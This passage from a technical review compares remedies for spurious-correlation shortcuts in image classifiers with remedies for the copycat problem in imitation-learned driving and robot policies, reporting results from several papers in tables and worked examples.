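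Keeping the error set fixed also mattered. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every ten passes from the mistakes of the model being trained, worst-group accuracy was only 77.1%. They do not have a full explanation, but one plausible reason is that as a model loses its bias, it also gets worse at detecting the cases where the bias fails.

### Retraining only the last layer

Both methods train a whole network to avoid the shortcut, which may be unnecessary. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ordinary classifiers on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against plain grey. One trained on the usual mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained without any birds on the wrong background, scored 38.4% and 94% respectively.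 Both had learned to recognise the birds, but they gave too much weight to the background when one was present.

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps every layer of the trained network except the last, which combines the network's features into a prediction. They refit that layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. Refitting on the original training data works less well.

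The remedy depends on the earlier layers having kept the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half is an easy but spurious feature and whose bottom half is a harder, reliable one. Even networks that misclassified every image whose halves conflicted usually kept the information needed to classify the bottom half. The exception was the most extreme case, in which the top half was a digit, the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, and the two agreed in every training image. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, likewise observe that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They fit the new classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significant improvements on several standard benchmarks.

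### How much depends on labelled validation data

The following table gives worst-group accuracies. The figures for ordinary training come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest come from a comparison by Garg and colleagues.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation, for choosing settings | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
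| Just Train Twice | Validation, for choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation, for fitting the last layer | 92.1% | 86.9% |

Garg and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers, so the table is not a new test. Every method in it relies on group labels at some stage.

Most of Just Train Twice's gain depends on having group labels for the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both worse than ordinary training with well-chosen settings. But the method needs few labels. With 119 labelled validation pictures from Waterbirds, a tenth of the usual number, it still reached 86.9%, and with half that many it reached 76.0%.

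Delzer and Bender re-tested group DRO and last-layer retraining under conditions closer to medical imaging, with scarce data and a shortcut almost as reliable in the validation set as in the training set. They ran each method once with true group labels and once with labels from an automated tool, which clusters pictures by the regions that most influenced the classifier. The tool worked less well with complex features and very small groups. Neither method performed best. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited pictures to the training data to break the link between shortcut and label, gave the most consistent improvements. When the shortcut fails in only a handful of pictures, creating more of them may help more than repeating the same few.

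Another re-test casts doubt on whether finding rare examples is enough to make a classifier learn from them. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored the examples in ten datasets by difficulty and trained classifiers on selected subsets. On the five datasets with detailed comparisons, two scores based on a trained model's errors and uncertainty were much better than chance at finding the rare examples. But training on subsets of difficult examples did not reliably produce high worst-group accuracy, even when the shortcut was weaker in those subsets. These experiments discarded the easy examples, whereas Just Train Twice keeps them, so the result is a reason for caution about selecting examples by difficulty but does not directly refute that method.

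Some newer methods try to avoid using group labels. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) train a classifier that also estimates its own uncertainty. They then retrain it, giving each example it classified correctly a weight of 1 and each example it misclassified a weight equal to its uncertainty about that example. They report significantly better worst-group accuracy across several types of network and data.

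### Why cloning prefers the copycat

To apply these ideas to driving, an engineer has to decide which frames count as rare. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* proposes keyframes, the recorded moments when the expert's action changes in a way that past actions do not predict. In the red-light example, the first frame with a green light is a keyframe.

The paper derives a condition for when behaviour cloning will prefer copying. Let ε_CP be the share of keyframes in the recordings D. For simplicity, suppose that the best copycat policy has a squared error of 1 at each keyframe and 0 everywhere else, so its mean squared error is ε_CP. Let θ^{R*} be the parameters of the policy that would earn the most reward when it acts. Cloning prefers the copycat if

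MSE_D(θ^{R*}) > ε_CP,

that is, if the good policy's training error exceeds the share of keyframes. A good policy has some training error because demonstrations are noisy, because networks do not fit camera images perfectly, and because driving well is not the same as matching every pedal movement. The condition is easier to meet when the expert's actions are steadier, which lowers ε_CP, or when the task is harder to learn, which raises the error on the left.

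In the earlier recording of 1,000 frames with ten changes of action, the copycat errs on 1% of frames, so it has a lower error than a good policy that errs on 3%. If each of the ten keyframes counts ten times, the total weight is 990 + 100 = 1,090. The copycat's errors make up 100 of that, or about 9%. The good policy's weighted error stays at 3% if its errors are spread evenly over keyframes and other frames, so it now has the lower error. Any keyframe weight above about 3.1 would be enough in this example.

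The result depends on which frames the good policy gets wrong. If it got five of the ten keyframes wrong, its weighted error would be almost 7%, and its advantage over the copycat would be small. As the paper acknowledges, the condition is also only a guide, because some other policy might have a lower error and a higher reward than the copycat.

### Keyframe weighting in practice

Real recordings do not come with marked keyframes, so the method has to find them first:

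1. Train a small network ψ to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. It has two layers and never receives an image.
2. Compute its squared error on each frame, APE_t = (ψ(a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …) − a_t)², which the paper calls the action prediction error.
3. Turn the errors into weights w_t = f(APE_t), where f never decreases. One option, the step function, gives a fixed extra weight to the frames with the largest errors. The other, the softmax, makes the weight grow exponentially with the error.
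4. Train the policy on its usual inputs to minimise Σ_t w_t (π_θ(õ_t) − a_t)².

The first three steps took less than 15 minutes on the largest dataset, and the same weights can be used to train any number of policies. With little data, the small network may memorise the keyframes, so the paper recommends measuring its errors on frames it was not trained on.

For driving, the paper gave the 10% of frames with the largest errors a weight of 5. This is gentler than the weighting in the worked example, because most of those frames are not sharp changes. With 10 keyframes among the 100 upweighted frames, the copycat's error would be 50/1,400, or 3.6%, slightly worse than the good policy's 3%.

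The driving tests used the densest standard traffic setting in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and the policies were trained on 100 hours of recordings. The robot tests used three simulated bodies seen through a camera. The table includes Wen and colleagues' adversary, which had not yet helped with camera images, and two methods discussed in later sections, history dropout and DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). History dropout randomly hides past images from the policy during training. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reached, and the learner is retrained on all the data. Driving scores are the percentage of test drives completed, and robot scores are rewards.

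| Method | Driving, speed given | Driving, speed hidden | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 601 | 4 | 481 |
| Cloning with history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 740 | 615 | 614 |
| Cloning with history and keyframe weights | 43.4 | 36.8 | 951 | 819 | 769 |
| Adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 | 735 | 270 | 534 |
| History dropout | 34.0 | 25.3 | 617 | 96 | 594 |
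| DAgger (120,000 expert labels for driving, 1,000 for robots) | 35.2 | 28.3 | 1,034 | 822 | 699 |

Among the methods that use only recordings, keyframe weighting scored best in every column. When the policy received the car's speed, however, the weighting only undid the damage from the history. The weighted policy completed 43.4% of drives, against 42.7% for a policy that saw only the current image, although it had fewer collisions (42.6 against 48.4 per hundred drives). The speed is probably most of what a history can add in this dataset, where the experts mainly drove in light traffic. With the speed hidden, a policy needs the history, and the weighting raised completed drives from 25.7% to 36.8%.

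Keyframe weighting's advantage over the adversary depends on the input. When the input was a short list of numbers giving the robot's joint positions, the adversary scored higher on Hopper (1,086 against 641) and HalfCheetah (1,250 against 1,023), and keyframe weighting scored higher on Walker2D (1,460 against 1,296).

The driving policies also copied less. The paper's test, like Wen and colleagues', measured how well past actions predict each policy's next action, with a larger error meaning less repetition. With the speed hidden, the error in hundredths was 1.602 for the expert, 0.741 for plain cloning with history and 1.305 for keyframe weighting. The keyframe-weighted policy therefore still repeated its actions more than the expert did.

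### Low average error and the copying shortcut

The paper also reports each policy's unweighted error on the driving recordings, which tests the condition for copying. As expected, when the policies were given the speed, plain cloning with history had a lower average error than the keyframe-weighted policy but drove worse.

With the speed hidden, the keyframe-weighted policy had the lower error even on the training data, 0.0167 against 0.0217 for plain cloning with history. Plain cloning was minimising exactly this error, but training missed the better solution. In that experiment, the policy learned to copy because copying was easy to learn, not because it had the lowest error. The paper suggests that rebalancing the data helped training get past the shortcut. This resembles what Geirhos and colleagues describe in classifiers, and it means weights can help even where the condition doesn't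 hold.

### The same method in two fields

Keyframe weighting and Just Train Twice both train a deliberately biased model, treat the examples it gets wrong as rare cases, and give those cases more weight when training the final model. In Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues keep the first model biased by stopping its training early, on the assumption that it learns the shortcut first. Keyframe weighting withholds the images, so the first model cannot learn to respond to traffic lights however long it trains. In Garg and colleagues' terms, ε is close to zero by design. This is possible because the engineer knows the shortcut in advance and past actions are easy to separate from the scene. It is harder to train a classifier on backgrounds alone, because someone must first mark where the animals are.

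The evidence also supports keeping the biased model fixed. The keyframe paper tried boosting, which repeatedly trains a policy on the full history and raises the weight of the examples it gets wrong. The resulting policies completed 3.0% of drives with the speed given and 10.0% with it hidden, far below plain cloning. Weighting actions by rarity also did badly, at 20.3% and 14.7%. A rare action can still be predictable, as when a driver is in the middle of a long left turn.

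Validation raises the same problem in both fields. The keyframe paper chose its weights by the reward that policies earned in the simulator, which plays the part of Liu and colleagues' group-labelled validation set. An engineer who has only recordings cannot do this, and average validation error is misleading. With the speed given, it ranked the three cloned policies in exactly the reverse order of their driving. But the small network has already labelled the keyframes, so the engineer can measure the error on keyframes alone, as a counterpart to worst-group accuracy. In the paper's figures for validation data, this error gives the right order in both settings:

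| Policy | Keyframe error, speed given | Drives completed | Keyframe error, speed hidden | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 0.042 | 42.7% | 0.111 | 9.2% |
| History | 0.048 | 33.0% | 0.076 | 25.7% |
| History and keyframe weights | 0.037 | 43.4% | 0.041 | 36.8% |

Two rankings of three policies are weak evidence, and a policy could do well on keyframes but fail on other frames. In the paper, policies trained with too large a weight on keyframes sometimes could not stay in their lane.

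Last-layer retraining could also carry over. An engineer would train a policy with history as usual, then refit its last layer on held-out frames, half of them keyframes and half ordinary frames. This would work only if the earlier layers of a copying policy still represent the traffic light. Kirichenko and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because copying fails at every keyframe and so never matches the expert perfectly. But the previous action is a very simple feature and a distant traffic light is a subtle one, and that kind of contrast caused problems in their hardest case.

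### Noisy frames and mixtures of robot data

Keyframe weighting can also use prediction errors to pick out the wrong frames. If a driver's foot slips, neither past actions nor the scene can predict the movement. The method would still raise the weight of this frame and push the policy towards fitting noise. The paper describes this as a possible failure, although it did not occur in its experiments.

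Researchers who apply group DRO to robot data have faced the same problem on a larger scale, with groups that are whole sources of demonstrations, such as different robots or kitchens. In *Re-Mix*, Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024) show how plain group DRO can go wrong. They replaced the actions in part of a robot dataset with random numbers, which no policy can learn to predict. Group DRO gave the random part 94.3% of the weight when the two parts had actions on different scales, and 15.8% after both were put on the same scale.

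Their main remedy is to compare the policy with a reference policy trained beforehand on the ordinary mixture. If L_i is the cloning loss on source i, the objective is

min over θ of max over α of Σ_i α_i [L_i(π_θ) − L_i(π_ref)],

where the weights α_i sum to one. A source that is hard for both policies has a small difference and so gets little weight. Sima, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ProMix*, illustrate this with two sources. On a noisy one, both policies have a loss of 0.90 and cannot improve. On a learnable one, the policy's loss is 0.60 and the reference's 0.50. Plain group DRO favours the noisy source because 0.90 is the larger loss, whereas the difference favours the learnable one, by 0.10 to 0.

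The reference policy must not have memorised the data, because its loss would then be near zero everywhere and subtracting it would change nothing. Hejna and colleagues found that taking the reference from a checkpoint just 50,000 training steps too late lowered success by over 15% on average. They then train a separate policy in the ordinary way, using the final weights to set how much data comes from each source.

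On a mixture of 11 datasets with 350,000 demonstrations, Re-Mix improved success with real robot arms by an average of 38% over mixing the datasets by size, and 32% over weights chosen by human experts. With a quarter of the data, the success rates were 82.5% for Re-Mix, 52.5% for the experts' weights and 37.5% for mixing by size. On a single large dataset divided into 32 scenes, the weights made no notable difference unless Hejna and colleagues also reduced the size of the dataset.

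*ProMix* makes the search for weights cheaper by running it on a small model, in 11 hours of graphics-processor time. By Sima and colleagues' estimate, a full-scale search would take 192 hours for a policy with seven billion parameters. They tested the weights on real robots with 9,500 demonstrations from seven sources:

| Weights | Average success | Success on the worst source |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all sources | 68.4% | 51.4% |
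| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without the reference policy | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| ProMix without a term that keeps the weights spread out | 73.8% | 48.7% |

The difference between ProMix and Re-Mix is within the margin of error. Removing the reference policy leaves roughly plain group DRO, which had hardly better success on the worst source than equal weights.

These methods make robot policies more reliable across tasks, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent copying. Like invariance methods, they rely on differences between sources, so they can't help if copying is equally accurate in every source. Their way of handling noise might be more useful if applied to each frame, by subtracting a reference policy's error from the small network's error. This would lower the weight of a slipping foot, where both errors are high, but keep the weight of a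 green light, where only the small network has a high error because its input doesn't include the light. Both papers weight whole sources, so this remains untested, and it would need a reference policy that is not itself a copycat.

### Where weighting stops

Weighting can raise the influence of any recorded situation, however rare, but it cannot help with situations the expert never met, because the weighted loss is a sum over recorded frames. The same limit applies to classifiers. If no waterbird in the training set appears on land, group DRO has no such group to weight. But someone can fill that gap before training by photographing a few dozen waterbirds on land, and training the classifier will not change which groups are missing.

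Weighting can't teach a policy what to do in situations missing from the recordings, and which situations are missing depends on the policy. If the expert always stopped at the white line, the recordings contain many red lights that turned green, and weighting can teach the policy to set off from the line. But a policy that brakes slightly too early stops ten metres short of the line, perhaps where the light is out of view. No recorded frame shows what to do there, and a retrained policy may stop somewhere else again. Weights based on how often the learner and expert visit each state, which belong to the view of copying as a product of feedback, have the same limit in states the expert never visited.

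The CARLA results probably understate this difficulty. The recordings included some recoveries, because the experimenters had disturbed 10% of the expert's actions and added views from left- and right-facing cameras. Even so, the keyframe-weighted policy completed fewer than half of its drives.

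## Copying as an ordinary shortcut: changing the inputs

An engineer can cut waterbirds out of existing pictures and paste them onto fields instead of photographing more waterbirds on land. Each edited picture keeps its label but gets a new background, so the background no longer predicts the label. This works even when the data contains no rare examples to weight more heavily. If a driving policy copies its previous action, an engineer can likewise edit or hide the parts of the input that reveal that action.

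### Editing pictures and texts

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made a network rely less on texture by changing the textures in its training images. They suspected that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, recognise an elephant by its skin more than by its outline. To test this, they made pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either cue, a standard network, ResNet-50, chose the shape 22% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the large shapes and the label but makes the texture uninformative. After training on the repainted pictures, the same type of network chose the shape 81% of the time.

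The change reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, because texture helps classify them. Training on both kinds of picture and then briefly on the originals alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the starting point.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the diagnosis of texture bias. They argue that in the conflict pictures the texture covers the background as well as the object and includes fragments of outline, while the human observers answered by clicking on silhouettes. They instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away texture left ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Shuffling the squares of a six-by-six grid, which destroys local shape, left it with 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe and 76% for people. Repainting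 did change what the networks relied on, but engineers should check that texture is the problem before editing it. The answer varies by field, since networks for medical images relied more on colour and networks for satellite images more on texture.

Backgrounds are hard to edit safely because they can contain useful information as well as spurious detail. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, trained networks to identify species in wildlife-camera pictures and tested them on new cameras. Without editing, the networks scored 30.2 on macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and averages over species. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera raised the score to 34.7, and using only backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded the same species raised it to 36.5. Habitat helps identify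 a species, since wild elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests, for example, but the exact arrangement of trees is spurious.

Gao and colleagues also analyse this trade-off in a linear model. Suppose there are D training cameras and p background features, some useful and some spurious. Let E be the extra error, on new cameras, of a model that ignores the background. Randomising the whole background gives an extra error of E, however many training cameras there are. Without editing, the extra error is at least E · (1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p. With 5 useful features, 500 spurious ones and 101 cameras, that is at least 80% of E. If the engineer randomises only the spurious features, the extra error shrinks roughly as (log D)/D once D is large compared with the number of useful features. An engineer who knows which features to edit can therefore use far fewer training environments than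 invariance methods need.

The same approach works for text. In some hospitals, patients with a given condition tend to see the same caregiver, so a classifier can guess the diagnosis from the writing style of the notes. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, used a language model to rewrite each note as other caregivers would have written it, and kept the diagnosis as the label. The resulting classifiers were more accurate on new data than ones trained with invariance methods. However, if one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the language model may treat blood pressure as part of that caregiver's style and invent a reading when imitating it. Feder and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model notes about similar patients. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via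 Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a stricter safeguard, in which the prompt lists words that the model must copy exactly.

All these methods assume that someone knows which edits leave the right answer unchanged. Repainting a cat in an image is safe if the label is "cat", but changing a blood pressure reading may change the diagnosis. Past motion encourages a shortcut in a driving policy, as habitat does in the wildlife pictures, but it also contains information that a good driver needs.

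### Hiding past motion

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at the self-driving company Waymo on about 60 days of expert driving. The policy's input is a set of overhead drawings of the road, the traffic lights and other road users. One drawing shows the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. The policy outputs the car's positions for the next two seconds.

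The policy can copy by extending the trail of the car's past positions. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a policy that stops at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down, so it never stops on the road. Their remedy, history dropout, deletes the trail from a random half of the training examples, leaving only the current position.

This changes the incentives in the red-light recording, where copying was right in 99% of frames and a policy that responded to the lights was right in 98%. If the history is removed from half the frames and the copying policy guesses correctly in half of those, its overall accuracy drops to about 75%. The other policy stays at 98% if it needs no history.

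A third policy would do slightly better than both. It copies when the history is visible and responds to the lights when it isn't, which makes it right in 98.5% of frames. On the road the history is always visible, so this policy would always copy. History dropout makes a policy learn to use the scene, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so when the history is visible. The method relies on training to produce one rule for both cases rather than this mixture, which scores only half a percentage point higher.

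Hiding the trail also hides the car's speed. Bansal and colleagues found that without the trail, the policy's prediction of the next position spread out along the direction of travel. In ChauffeurNet the loss of information is limited, because the trail contains only the car's own motion and the movements of other road users appear in separate drawings. A camera records both together, so hiding past frames also hides how fast the car ahead is approaching, or a pedestrian who has just stepped behind a van.

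Bansal and colleagues used history dropout in every version they compared, so their results do not isolate its effect. To check what the final version responded to, they ran it in 20 simulated scenes with and without a stop sign. It behaved correctly in all of them, which suggests that it relied on the sign.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen and colleagues later tried history dropout on camera images in CARLA. In dense traffic, the share of drives that ran out of time fell from 36.1% to 20.3%, but the share with a collision rose from 30.2% to 45.3%. The share of completed drives hardly changed, at 35.6% compared with 34.1%. One would expect these results if the policy copied less but also had less information about the movement around it.

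The test data can also make such remedies look better than they are. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) report in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that researchers often evaluate them on the original datasets, where the future still follows closely from the past. Their benchmark combines the same second of past motion with several destinations, such as a left turn and a lane change, so a planner that just extends the past motion can't be right for all of them.

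### Edits that change the right answer

Bansal and colleagues made another kind of edit for a different purpose. They moved the midpoint of a recorded stretch of driving by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the new midpoint, to the original end. In the edited example, the car has drifted from its lane and the label is a path back.

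History dropout keeps the expert's action as the label, because the right action is the same whether or not the policy can see the history. Moving the car changes the right action, so the engineer has to supply a new label. The edited example simulates a recovery that the expert never had to make. It can fill some of the gaps that weighting leaves, but only near the recorded path and for mistakes that the engineer anticipated. It would not help a car that stays stopped after a red light turns green.

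Bansal and colleagues tested recovery from drifting by starting the car off-centre on the approach to a bend in 20 simulated scenes. The version with history dropout alone never recovered. Every version trained on the edited paths recovered in at least half the scenes, and two recovered in all 20. Those two were also trained with penalties for hitting things or leaving the road, and with less weight on imitation. The recordings contained no collisions, so the collision penalty could only take effect on the edited paths, some of which ran into other cars. The final version drove much better than the version with history dropout alone, although its error on the expert recordings was larger.

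This kind of edit is easy with drawings, because a program can redraw the scene around the moved car. For camera images, engineers have long used extra viewpoints instead, such as the left- and right-facing cameras in the CARLA recordings. The left-facing camera's view resembles what the driver would see if the car had swung to the left, so the appropriate label is to steer back to the right.

### Dropping whole objects

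An engineer may not know which part of an image gives the previous action away. In the video game Pong, for example, a cloned policy learned to rely on the score display. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes hiding objects at random, so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The method is called OREO and has two stages:

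1. Train a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512, and to rebuild the image from the codes. Regions that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code or similar ones.
2. Train the policy by behaviour cloning. For each example, drop every code with probability 0.5 and set the policy's features to zero wherever a dropped code appears.

Ordinary dropout also sets features to zero, but it chooses them one at a time. If a number on the screen covers several grid cells, the cells that dropout leaves intact may still reveal it. OREO is more likely to remove the whole number.

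The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action printed as a number in the corner of the screen. The policy received one frame at a time, so reading the number was its most direct way to copy the previous action. The paper scales scores so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Plain cloning averaged 73.2%, ordinary dropout 79.0% and OREO 105.6%. De Haan and colleagues' causal method averaged 71.7% without its interactive step. The gains varied by game, and OREO scored well below plain cloning in Asterix.

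OREO also helped policies trained on 150 demonstrations in CARLA. On routes with other traffic, success rose from 18% to 30%, compared with 26% for ordinary dropout. However, the printed number is easier to handle than real copying because it stays in one place and has no other use, whereas the motion between two camera frames is spread over the whole image. The paper reports that OREO also works with several frames, but its main experiments do not test this.

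### PrimeNet

PrimeNet, the method in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, adds an input, whereas all the edits above remove something. Wen and colleagues give the main network a rough answer computed from the most important part of the input. The network can then reach a low error by using this answer, which is easier than learning the harmful shortcut. They tested the method on animal pictures and driving, so their results offer the most direct evidence on whether a remedy can transfer between classification and imitation.

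The engineer first chooses a function k that extracts the key input. For an animal picture, k(x) is a crop around the most prominent object, which an existing program finds. For a driving policy, it is the latest camera frame. A small priming network g turns the key input into a rough answer ζ, and the main network f receives ζ together with the complete input:

ζ = g(k(x)), ŷ = f(x, ζ).

Both networks learn to predict the correct label y. Wen and colleagues use a stop-gradient, which blocks the main network's training signal from reaching g, so that g learns only from its own errors.

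In the first frame where the light is green, the history suggests braking because the car was standing still. The priming network has only the latest frame, so it can't infer the previous action from motion and has to use the light. If it predicts throttle, the main network can pass that prediction on, which is easier than comparing seven images to infer the driver's last action. The main network still has the history, so it can correct the rough prediction when the car is going too fast.

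The main network could still ignore ζ and copy as before. Wen and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to find that solution, because networks tend to learn simple functions of their inputs first, especially linear ones. They prove this for an idealised model of a wide network early in training. In that setting, if a linear function and a more complicated one both fit the training data, the trained network stays close to the linear one on new data, even where the two differ. Adding ζ as an input makes using the rough answer a linear function.

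They illustrate this with a regression problem. The labels come from f₁(x) = 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with a little noise, for x between 0 and 1. Another function, f₂(x) = 1.5x⁴ + 2x, stays within about 0.12 of f₁ in that range but differs from it by 24 at x = 2. The table shows the trained network's root mean squared error against each function for x between 1 and 2.

| Extra input | Error against f₁ | Error against f₂ |
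|---|---|---|
| None (always 0) | 18.126 | 8.838 |
| x⁴ | 9.062 | 0.258 |
| x⁵ | 0.243 | 9.075 |

The extra input determines which function the network learns, even though it adds no information that the network couldn't calculate from x. With x⁴ as the extra input, the network learned f₂, although f₁ had produced the labels. A badly chosen key input could mislead a classifier or a policy in the same way, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

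### The same remedy on animals and cars

For the animal test, Wen and colleagues used NICO, a dataset that labels each picture with both an animal and a context, such as "on grass" or "at home". They trained on seven contexts for each of ten animals and tested on all ten contexts. Ordinary training reached 42.6% accuracy, and PrimeNet reached 49.0%. Invariant risk minimization scored 41.5%, and Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each picture, scored 43.8%.

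Most of PrimeNet's gain came from the crop. A classifier given only the cropped animal scored 47.5%, achieving about three quarters of the improvement. PrimeNet did do better on pictures from familiar contexts, scoring 71.1% compared with 62.8% for the crop alone.

The next table gives the imitation results. The driving columns show outcomes per hundred drives in dense CARLA traffic with the car's speed hidden, and the last two columns show rewards for simulated robots with noisy velocity readings. The driving figures are not directly comparable with those from the keyframe paper because all the driving policies here output a single acceleration value instead of separate throttle and brake commands, a change that helped most methods.

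| Method | Completed | Collisions | Out of time | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with history | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 | 2,922 | 639 |
| Cloning, latest frame only | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 | 4,198 | 489 |
| Average of those two policies | 41.7 | 43.7 | 15.0 | 4,659 | 729 |
| PrimeNet | 49.3 | 39.4 | 12.0 | 4,798 | 1,448 |
| Adversary | 31.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 3,727 | 1,148 |
| Keyframe weights | 41.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 | 2,930 | 1,062 |
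| History dropout | 35.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 | 4,069 | 1,215 |
| DAgger | 42.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 4,097 | 1,842 |

PrimeNet completed more drives than any other method and cut the number that ran out of time by two thirds. But collisions rose from 30.2 to 39.4, perhaps partly because a car that never leaves a red light has fewer chances to hit anything. In lighter traffic, the collision rate stayed about the same while completed drives rose from 67.1% to 81.1%.

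Using the key input alone worked nearly as well as PrimeNet for classifying animals, but it was the worst option for driving. With only the latest frame, the policy couldn't infer the car's speed, and Wen and colleagues report that it kept accelerating on straight roads. The remedy transfers to driving, but the harmful cue can be removed entirely only in the animal task. PrimeNet works for driving because it keeps the history but makes the policy rely on it less.

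Further tests support this explanation. When the priming network received the whole history instead of the latest frame, completed drives fell to 37.1%, so the gain did not come from having a second network. Wen and colleagues also set the rough answer by hand, first to no throttle and then to strong throttle. This changed the output a lot when the car was starting and less once it was moving.

PrimeNet did better in CARLA than DAgger, even though DAgger had 150,000 expert labels. This favours the view that copying is an ordinary shortcut, since changing the inputs helped more than correcting the policy's own mistakes. The robot results favour that view less, because DAgger scored far higher than PrimeNet on HalfCheetah and clearly higher on Hopper.

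### Predicting only the change

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang et al., 2022) also separates the latest frame from the history, but restricts what the policy can learn from the history. A memory network receives all the frames and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, r_t = a_t − a_{t−1}. The policy network receives only the memory network's internal features, m_t, and the latest frame. A stop-gradient prevents the policy's loss from training the memory network to pass on the previous action.

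The aim is for m_t to say as much as possible about the next action beyond what the previous action already reveals. In information theory this quantity is the conditional mutual information I(m_t; a_t | a_{t−1}), and it has a simple lower bound:

I(m_t; a_t | a_{t−1}) = H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m_t, a_{t−1}) ≥ H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m_t).

Here H measures uncertainty. The equality holds because, given the previous action, the next action and the change determine each other. The inequality holds because extra information never increases uncertainty on average. The first term on the right depends only on the recordings, so training can raise the bound by making the change easier to predict from m_t.

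The change in the expert's action is zero in every frame during the wait at the red light, then becomes large at the first green frame, where copying fails. A memory network that always predicted zero change would still have a low average error, because the expert's action barely changes in 68.8% of the CARLA frames. Its features would not help the policy network, but the policy network could still respond to the light in the latest frame.

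The method leaves some information about the previous action in the features. At a green light, a driver who was braking should change action but one who was already accelerating should not, so some of this information is useful to the memory network. Chuang and colleagues measured how much remained by training another network to recover the previous action from the features. That network's mean squared error was 0.0483 for plain cloning, 0.0504 for keyframe weighting and 0.0750 for their method.

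In the same dense CARLA traffic, the policy completed 52.0% of drives and PrimeNet completed 49.3%, a difference within the variation between training runs. In a town that was not in the recordings, the policy completed 25.7%, compared with 15.3% for plain cloning.

Much of the gain seems to come from splitting the network so that the latest frame has its own route to the output, as in PrimeNet. Chuang and colleagues tested two variants with this split. When they trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which should have encouraged copying, the policy still completed 47.0% of drives. When they trained it to predict the next action, the policy completed 41.3%, compared with 34.1% for plain cloning.

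### Freezing the history

Chuang and colleagues also tested copying directly, by changing the history but not the current scene. They took frames from expert recordings in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving. They replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, so the car appeared to be standing still. A policy that responds to an open road should still drive, but one that copies should stop.

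Plain cloning with history switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, keyframe weighting in 22.96% and the new method in 16.18%. In the same kind of test by Wen and colleagues, PrimeNet switched in 27.89% of cases and plain cloning in 66.43%. Because the two results for plain cloning differ so much, the percentages are best compared only within each paper.

Some of these stops may be reasonable. Freezing the history also makes the car ahead appear stationary, and a careful driver would wait behind it. Chuang and colleagues count every stop as an error because they judged that nothing in the scenes required one. Even if a few scenes did require a stop, every policy received the same frames, so the large differences between policies still indicate that the treated ones relied less on their apparent past motion.

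## Copying as a mistake about causes: targeted interventions

Chuang and colleagues used an intervention to diagnose a trained policy by freezing its history. De Haan and colleagues had earlier proposed interventions as a remedy, to find the real causes of the expert's action and restrict the policy to them.

### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues imagine two driving policies with identical networks. The first receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a small light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, which amounts to copying the previous action and is nearly always right on the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the policy never starts to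 brake.

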